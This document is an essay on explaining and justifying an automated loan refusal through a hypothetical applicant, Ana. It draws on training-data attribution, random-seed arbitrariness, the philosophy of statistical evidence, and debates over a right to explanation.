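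The last row changes how a borrower behaved, whereas leave-one-out removes the borrower's record. Even with a limit of 30%, Ana would have got the loan if one of the four had repaid, because the rate would then have been exactly 30%.

Real training sets are much larger. If 4,000 of 10,000 similar borrowers had defaulted, the bank would have to remove 770 defaulters from the data to bring the default rate below a 35% limit. Ana would learn much more from "About 40% of people with your answers defaulted" than from a list of 770 names.

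Individual records can still help Ana contest a decision. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) mention in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that people could challenge a decision if the examples behind it were of poor quality. If one of the four had repaid but a clerk had mistakenly recorded a default, correcting the record would get Ana the loan under either limit. She could not discover that error from her own form or the model's weights.

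### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large network once for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique to estimate the result instead. Their formula for the influence of a training example $z$ on a case of interest $z_{\text{test}}$ is

$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_z$$

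- $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. The loss measures how wrong the model is about an example, and the gradient shows how it would change if each of the trained weights, $\hat\theta$, changed slightly. The gradient gives the direction in which $z$ pulls the weights.
- $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse accounts for how strongly the other examples resist the pull.
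- $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient for the case of interest. It converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the loss on that case.

The formula estimates the effect of giving $z$ slightly more weight in training. Removing $z$ from the $n$ examples lowers its weight in the average by $1/n$, so the estimated effect of removing it is $-\mathcal I/n$.

We can check the method on the ten borrowers. The model has one parameter, the estimated default rate $\theta$. Let $y$ be 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$. Training gives $\hat\theta=0.4$. The gradient for a defaulter is $0.4-1=-0.6$, and the Hessian is 1. Giving a defaulter more weight therefore raises $\hat\theta$ by 0.6 per unit of added weight, and removing one should change it by $-0.6/10=-0.06$. The predicted default rate is then 34%, close to the true 33.3%. For two defaulters,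 the method doubles the change and predicts 28%, but the true rate is 25%. The error grows with the size of the group because the method calculates the effect of each removal as if the others hadn't happened.

The derivation assumes that training has found the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upward in every direction, like a bowl. Both assumptions hold for the ten borrowers, but neural networks usually violate them. Koh and Liang first tested the method on a simple model that recognises handwritten digits, where the assumptions hold. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They also found an image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7. So a past borrower with the same outcome as Ana wouldn't necessarily have made the model more likely to predict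 that outcome for her.

### What attribution finds in language models

Even computing the Hessian is impractical for a model with millions of weights. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several ways to avoid this. Some methods approximate the Hessian, compress the gradients or follow the course of training, while others train many models on random subsets of the data and compare them.

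In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that approximate or ignore the Hessian. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For cases that a model got right only if it had seen those sentences, they checked whether the methods ranked those sentences highly. For constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts.

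Many of the other high-ranked sentences were related to the target. "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia, the method that did best overall returned mostly sentences that mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris but not France. A similar method applied to Ana's refusal might return borrowers who had the same income as her, instead of those from whom the network learned to take points off recent movers.

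The bank should therefore check any attribution by changing the data and retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which attribution estimates only weakly matched the effects of such changes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces interpretable parts of a language model to training data, then tests these links by changing the data and measuring the effect on how circuits form. If this method worked for a credit model, engineers could tell Ana which records had led the model to combine missed payments with years at an address.

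### Repeating the training

Training starts with random weights and uses the examples in a shuffled order. A number called the random seed determines both. If programmers remove a borrower from the training data and retrain with a new seed, they can't tell from one comparison whether the removal or the new seed changed the result.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this problem with two small training sets, one of 150 handwritten digits and one of 500 photographs. They trained networks from ten random starting points, with and without each image, and tested whether the effect of removing the image could be distinguished from random variation between runs. The average p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance alone, was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. When the starting weights were fixed and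 only the order of the training images varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting weights caused much of the variation.

A few images did have consistent effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only in such cases. Their networks and datasets were tiny, but later work has found similar problems in other settings. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested an attribution score on language models learning by trial and error. The score did better than chance on one batch of a model's outputs (0.624, where 0.5 is chance). On a fresh batch from the same model, it reached only 0.526, which could be due to chance.

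Influence rankings may be more stable for models that work with tables, as most credit models do. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compared the rankings for such models across seeds and stages of training. They scored 0.85 for stability, and 0.91 when the researchers grouped the training examples by the process that had generated them. The data were artificial, so results for real borrowers might be messier. Still, a bank could probably give Ana a more reliable explanation by describing a group of past borrowers than by describing one of them.

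Researchers have also tried to define influence to account for chance. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) predict how the range of outcomes across training runs depends on the data. A bank might then tell Ana that 60 of 100 runs refuse her with a certain borrower's record and 50 without it. Those figures describe her chances before training, but she wants to know about the network that refused her. *MAGIC* (2025) comes closer to her question by fixing the seed so that only the data change, though the answer might differ with another seed.

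### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining can change the decision too. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained sets of 50 medical image classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiments, 998 of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best network in their set. Yet some patients would have got a different diagnosis from a different network. The networks disagreed on 1.2% of the images in the most stable set and on about 50% in the least stable. These figures include images where only one of the 50 networks gave a different diagnosis.

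Small changes to the training data can have a similar effect. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models for an American university, using the same method and inputs but slightly different past admissions data. The models were about equally accurate, but they put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers. Showing the higher score made hardly any difference to an applicant's chance of admission. This is reassuring about those officers, who also read essays and references and applied no cut-off, but it is weak evidence about a bank that refuses everyone who scores below 5.

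*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research which found that models disagree most about people near the cut-off, and disproportionately about people from minority groups. However, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that many different models may exist and still agree about most people, so a bank would need to measure how often its own candidate models disagree.

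Models can also make the same predictions while relying on different variables. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that gave identical predictions for every applicant in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

### "A different random seed would have approved you"

Suppose Ana's bank trains 100 networks with different random seeds, finds them equally accurate, and picks one. That network refuses her, but 40 of the others would have approved her. A complete mechanistic account of the chosen network wouldn't reveal this, because it would describe only that network. If the bank tells her about the seeds, has it answered "why me?"

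By citing the random seed, the lender has answered one narrow version of the refused applicant's "why me?", which compares the network it used with the networks it might have used. It hasn't explained why Ben got a loan and she didn't, since the same seed produced the network that scored them both. The seed also doesn't justify refusing her, and she can't change it.

But hearing about the seed could help Ana object. If the bank says her record shows she is a bad risk, she can reply that 40 equally accurate networks, trained on the same past cases, would have approved her. The bank might answer that it had to pick one, and that picking at random was fair. But a lottery is usually fair because everyone has the same chance, and here an applicant's chance depends on how many of the networks would approve her. The bank also picks only once, so the chosen network will keep refusing Ana however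 often she applies with the same answers. If other lenders buy it, they will refuse her too.

The bank could also use several networks and pass a case to a human expert when they disagree too much, as Lockfisch and colleagues recommend. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) develops a method that makes no prediction when the result would be arbitrary. Human review costs money, and the reviewer's decision may be arbitrary too. But if the bank knew its networks disagreed about Ana and refused her without further review, it would have trouble defending the decision.

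### Judged by what others did

Even if every seed gave the same result, Ana could still complain that the bank had judged her by other people's behaviour. She never met the four defaulters and couldn't have made them repay. The bank can truthfully reply that it used her own answers, but it counted them against her only because of what other people with the same answers had done.

The bank also decided who counted as similar to Ana. Suppose five of the ten had moved for work, as she did, and only one of those five defaulted. Her group's default rate would then be 20%, and she would get the loan under either limit. The rates for the group of five and the group of ten are both correct. Training-data attribution can show which records affected the decision, but not which group the bank should have used.

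Philosophers of law have discussed a similar complaint for decades. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that a cab forces Mrs Smith off the road at night and injures her. She couldn't see the cab's colour, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. A civil court normally needs only to find a claim more probable than not, and it is 60% probable that a Red Cab driver was responsible. Yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay on this evidence alone.

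A higher probability doesn't remove the unease. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five. A single pellet kills the third man. The probability that it came from the first man's gun is 95%, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong.

Thomson suggests that people feel the lack of individualised evidence, meaning evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers earlier that evening could explain why one of them caused the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab nearby soon afterwards, his drunkenness could explain both accidents. The share of red cabs on the road has no such connection to this accident.

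Thomson thinks individualised evidence provides something like a guarantee, though she accepts that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. Someone who knows only that Bert holds five of 100 lottery tickets can be 95% sure that he will lose, but doesn't know that he will, even if he does. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, she concludes that if a court's verdict is correct, that shouldn't be just luck.

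On this account, some of the evidence about Ana may be individualised. If she missed a payment because her income is unreliable, the same cause could later make her default. Moving house a year ago is less obviously connected to a default. Tracing the four defaulters' influence on the model doesn't help, because it shows how their defaults led to Ana being refused, while Thomson would ask for a connection between facts about Ana and her own future default.

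But Thomson's argument applies less directly to loans than to trials. A court that finds against Red Cab declares that Red Cab caused the accident. A bank that rejects Ana claims only that the risk is too high, and a statistic can support that claim. The bank needn't declare that she will default, and with a group default rate of 40%, it should expect her to repay. The argument has more force against a public authority that accuses someone of benefit fraud because most similar claims were fraudulent. That accusation is about a past act, like the claim against Red Cab.

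### In defence of statistics

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer argues that the contrast between statistical and individualised evidence is exaggerated. When a witness says the cab was red, we believe her because people who say such things are usually right, which is a generalisation from other cases. Thomson could accept this and reply that the colour of the cab still helped to cause the testimony. But Schauer's point counts against anyone who wants the bank to judge Ana without generalising at all, because a lender can't interpret her missed payment without knowing something about how other people with missed payments behave.

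The philosopher Lewis Ross lists Thomson's causal account among the leading explanations of why people resist bare statistics, but argues that courts should sometimes rely on such statistics. He draws on civil cases about harmful drugs and asbestos. In a Californian case from 1980, a woman blamed her tumour on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but couldn't show which company had made the pills. The state's supreme court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their market share. Requiring individualised evidence would have left people like her without compensation.

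This is a good reason to accept statistics when nothing better is available. It is a weaker reason for Ana's bank, which could ask her why she missed the payment and why she moved. If finding out would cost more than a small loan is worth, the bank can defend relying on the default rate, at least until she offers the information herself.

Defenders of automated decisions can add that people generalise from past cases too. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in a man with bushy eyebrows, neither of them can be sure that his eyebrows played no part. Felix, the loan officer who refused Ana, may have formed his view of people who moved recently from a few bad loans early in his career, and nobody can retrain him without those borrowers to see whether he would have approved her.

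So replacing the network with Felix wouldn't spare Ana from being judged by what strangers did. She might be worse off in one respect, because the bank can count the cases its network learned from but not the ones Felix learned from. But if Felix reconsidered after hearing why she moved, he could compare her with borrowers who had moved for the same reason instead of with everyone who moved a year ago.

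## When knowledge of the mechanism changes whether a decision is justified

Felix has to know that Ana's move affected the refusal before he can compare her with other people who moved for work. So knowing how a decision was made can help determine whether it is justified, even though a description of the mechanism doesn't justify it by itself. A fact about the mechanism could relate to the bank's justification in three ways.

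- It could be the justification. The fact that the score was −2 would then have to count in favour of refusing Ana all on its own, and it doesn't.
- It could be a premise of the justification. If the bank says it applied the same rule to Ana as to everyone else, its defence works only if the network really did so.
- It could be evidence. If Ana's surname lowered her score, that counts against the bank's claim to have treated her fairly. If the surname had no effect, that supports the claim.

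Many justifications don't rely on any claim about the mechanism. If the bank says that 30% of borrowers like Ana default, anyone can check this in the repayment records without examining the network. They can often check even a claim about the network by running it on an edited copy of her form, unless no edit would isolate the factor in dispute, as with the colleges in the hiring study.

Learning where a belief came from can make it irrational to keep the belief, even if it doesn't show that the belief is false. *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (Korman and Locke, 2021) gives the example of Nysha, who reads in a book that Namibia has monarch butterflies. She then learns that the author has had no contact with Namibia, even through books or photographs, and made everything up. There may still be monarch butterflies in Namibia, but the book no longer gives Nysha any reason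 to think so.

One explanation is that Nysha has learned that her belief has no suitable connection to the truth. Korman and Locke note that crude versions of this idea would rule out beliefs about the future. This matters for loans because a default that hasn't happened can't have caused the bank's prediction. The connection has to be less direct, such as a common cause of a missed payment and a later default. If the bank found that its model had marked an applicant down because of her file number, there would be no such connection, and the bank could no longer treat her score as a sign of risk.

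### Evidence against a decision

The most serious discovery would be that a forbidden factor influenced the decision. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe a couple who applied for the Apple Card when Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched it in August 2019. The husband's credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said it did not base decisions on factors like gender. But a model can infer gender from other data, so leaving it out of the inputs wouldn't rule out its influence. New York's financial regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against applicants for the card.

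How far a test should change an auditor's mind depends on its error rates. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that Ana's surname decided her refusal by a larger model. She neutralises the model's feature for foreign surnames and runs the file again. Suppose this changes the decision in 80% of cases where the surname had decided it, and in 2% of the others, because the edit disturbs something else. If Ana's decision changes, then

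$$P(\text{surname decided}\mid\text{change})=\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.02}\approx0.68$$

If the edit doesn't change the decision, the probability falls to about 1%. A change is a good reason for the bank to investigate, but an auditor who accused the bank on this result alone would be wrong about a third of the time. If the edit changed 10% of the other decisions instead of 2%, the probability after a change would be only about 30%.

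An error in the data changes a decision only if the decision depended on the faulty figure. A wrongly reported missed payment would be unfair to both Ana and Grace, but only Ana would lose a loan because of it, since Grace's income is too low to qualify anyway.

Sometimes the data are correct but the method is faulty. Robodebt, an Australian government system, checked whether people had been overpaid benefits by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when they claimed benefits. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, reports that once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct mistakes without detailed information about their own cases. The only part of the mechanism they needed to know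 was how it averaged income.

The bank's letter might also cite a reason that didn't affect the decision. Suppose it cites Ana's move, but a trace shows that the manager's note determined the outcome. The trace would refute the letter's explanation, but not the claim that recent movers are bad risks. The bank could still use that claim to justify the refusal, but this would be a new defence, and Ana could reasonably ask whether the bank also refuses recent movers whose files contain no such note.

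### Good reasons and an irrelevant process

Suppose a bug makes the bank's software refuse everyone whose file number ends in 7, as Ana's does. When engineers find the bug, they run her form through the network and get −2. The bank also has good evidence that people with her answers often default, so it would have refused her anyway, and with good reason. Did the bank wrong her?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) writes about power that governs people. He thinks that a person subject to a decision often has no valid complaint if there were good enough reasons for it, unless perhaps it infringed her right to due process. But he thinks the rest of the community clearly does have a complaint when someone uses such power illegitimately. He also thinks good procedures should prevent decisions that are right only by accident, as well as wrong ones.

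Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration, both epistemic and practical, to the people they decide about. The bank based its decision on a digit in a file number, which carries no information about Ana, so it gave her no consideration at all. If such duties exist, the bank violated them and Ana has a complaint of her own, even though the bank could have defended refusing her.

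It is harder to say how much consideration a bank owes each of its many applicants. Perhaps its staff considered Ana sufficiently if they thought carefully about people in her position when they chose the inputs. Such duties also don't always favour transparent systems. Grant and colleagues treat violations of these duties as a weighty reason against opaque systems, but Ana's network is completely transparent and still can't take account of why she moved.

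The bank seems to have wronged Ana, but not by depriving her of a loan. Before the rerun, nobody could distinguish her from the people who had lost a loan because of the bug. If the network would have approved 60 out of every 100 applicants the bug refused, she was more likely than not to be one of those people. The bank should therefore recheck every refusal the bug caused, even though some may turn out to be right. It should also give Ana a chance to respond to its new reasons. American courts apply a similar principle to federal agencies. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they have generally upheld an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on, even if better ones were available.

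### What the bank owes, and to whom

Even if nothing went wrong in Ana's case, she may have a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh argues that people have such a right against powerful institutions that they can't realistically avoid. They need to be able to influence these institutions' rules, plan around them and contest mistakes, which she calls informed self-advocacy. She thinks this need is important enough to justify requiring explanations, provided the burden is tolerable.

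Vredenburgh also argues that evidence of unfairness is often not enough. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Kyle had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that someone in Kyle's position with no lawyer in the family would probably not have complained. Most people can't tell whether a test is objectionable unless they know why the employer thinks it is relevant.

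Vredenburgh therefore thinks decision-makers must state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. They must also provide causal information about what people generally need to do to get the outcome they want. For Ana, this could include why years at an address offset missed payments and what helps borrowers repay, but it needn't include the causal history of her own refusal. Vredenburgh would also give people free experts to help them use the explanations. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received denial notices that read "failure to cooperate" and could no longer phone a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing.

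Cordasco and Véliz object that an explanation can support self-advocacy only if it is reliable and can be checked independently. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when people have to discover the criteria for a good decision as they go. Self-advocacy therefore can't support a general right to explanation by itself, though legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in some cases. The objection seems stronger for choosing a colleague than for lending, since a bank can say fairly exactly what it wants to predict and can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a simpler model. Vredenburgh would accept more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits, but would rule out some opaque methods when it imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to.

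Kim and Routledge base the right to an explanation on trust. People can't foresee everything a company will do with their data, so their consent is incomplete without some assurance that they can trust the company. Kim and Routledge argue that a company's readiness to explain its decisions afterwards uniquely helps provide that assurance. Some of these explanations would help people seek redress, and others would help them decide whether to opt out.

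The word "unique" makes the argument vulnerable, because an independent audit or a guarantee of human review might also give Ana grounds for trust. Consent is also a weak foundation. Lazar, discussing digital platforms, argues that consent is morally effective only if people have a reasonable alternative. A person who needs a benefit to pay the rent can't freely refuse to let the authority's model assess the claim.

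Lazar thinks decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community, because people must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. None of the constables can prove their authority to anyone they confront, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give them any. For automated systems, he wants a reasonably competent citizen to be able to find out which rules and data a system uses, whether small changes would overturn its decisions, and who authorised it. He doesn't think this requires technical explanations of how inscrutable models work.

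Lazar would allow decision-makers to explain a system to elected representatives instead of to the people it affects, to stop people from gaming it. The community could then get its explanation while Ana gets none. A single bank probably does not govern anyone by refusing a loan, though a credit agency such as SCHUFA comes closer, since almost every bank refuses people with low scores.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no right to an explanation. They say that such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what matters, depending on the kind of explanation meant. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

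The mortgage study gives them some support, since anyone with access to the model could have changed the applicant's name and found the few decisions that depended on it. But applicants normally have no such access, and it is hard to know how rare the other cases are while most refusals go unexamined. A regulator could estimate this by investigating a random sample in depth. If only one refusal in 10,000 were unjustified in a way that only an explanation would reveal, regular audits might protect people better than a right to an explanation. If it were one in 50, the argument from rarity would look much weaker.

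### Who could supply the reasons

None of these positions makes the network the source of the bank's reasons. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, criticises explanations that focus on how models work and neglect the moral and political choices of the people who design and deploy them. She writes about governments, and wants them to justify whole systems publicly by standards open to political debate.

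Pamuk is wary even of telling people what they could change. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents they must move house to keep their child. They would have little choice but to follow the advice, even if it made no sense to them, so the explanation would increase the state's power over their lives. Telling Ana to spend four and a half years at one address is a milder case. She can use the advice, but it doesn't help her question the rule.

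At Ana's bank, people chose the target, the inputs and the cut-off. They can explain why they wanted to predict default instead of profit, and why they think it is fair to consider how long an applicant has lived at an address. Nobody chose the weight of −2 directly, but somebody decided to use a network that contains it.

We can work through a possible reason for the cut-off. Suppose the bank gains $g$ when a borrower repays and loses $L$ when one defaults. If the probability of default is $p$, it expects to profit from a loan when

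$$(1-p)g-pL>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{g}{g+L}$$

If the bank gains 1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on each default, it breaks even when 20% of borrowers default. Suppose past borrowers with a score of 5 defaulted at about that rate, but 30% of borrowers like Ana default. If the bank lent to ten people like her, it would expect to gain 7,000 from the seven who repaid and lose 12,000 on the three who didn't.

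This is a reason for the cut-off, but Ana couldn't work it out from the network, which contains neither the gain nor the loss. The calculation also leaves out the harm a refusal does to the seven people who would have repaid. A public lender might count that harm and set a lower cut-off, and Ana could argue that her bank should too.

### An answer for Ana

With this information, the bank could answer her in five sentences. Suppose the bank uses a larger model that makes the same decisions as the small network, and that everything in its letter is true.

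| What the bank writes | Does it need evidence about the mechanism? |
|---|---|
| "We refused you because you missed a payment in the past two years and have lived at your address for only one year." | Yes, but rerunning her form with different answers is enough. |
| "With the same income and payment record, you would have got the loan if you had lived there for five years." | Yes, but one rerun is enough. |
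| "Neither your surname nor our branch manager's note affected the result." | Yes. The bank should rerun the file with other surnames and without the note, and may need to look inside the model for less obvious influences. |
| "We count recent moves because, among borrowers with a missed payment, 30% of recent movers defaulted, compared with 10% of settled borrowers, and we lose money when more than 20% of a group default." | No, it needs repayment records and the bank's accounts. |
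| "Our credit committee stands by this rule, but if the payment record is wrong or you had a good reason for moving, a loan officer who can overrule the score will review your case." | No, it needs people with the authority to make this commitment and keep it. |

The letter answers Ana's question about Ben without revealing anything about him. The sentence about her surname and the note is the hardest to establish, because a test can miss an influence. The bank should therefore also be ready to say how it checked. Ana may still disagree with the bank's reasons and argue, for instance, that it should offer her a smaller loan.

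If nobody at the bank can supply the default rates, tracing the model in more detail won't provide them. The bank should either collect them or stop counting the move against her.
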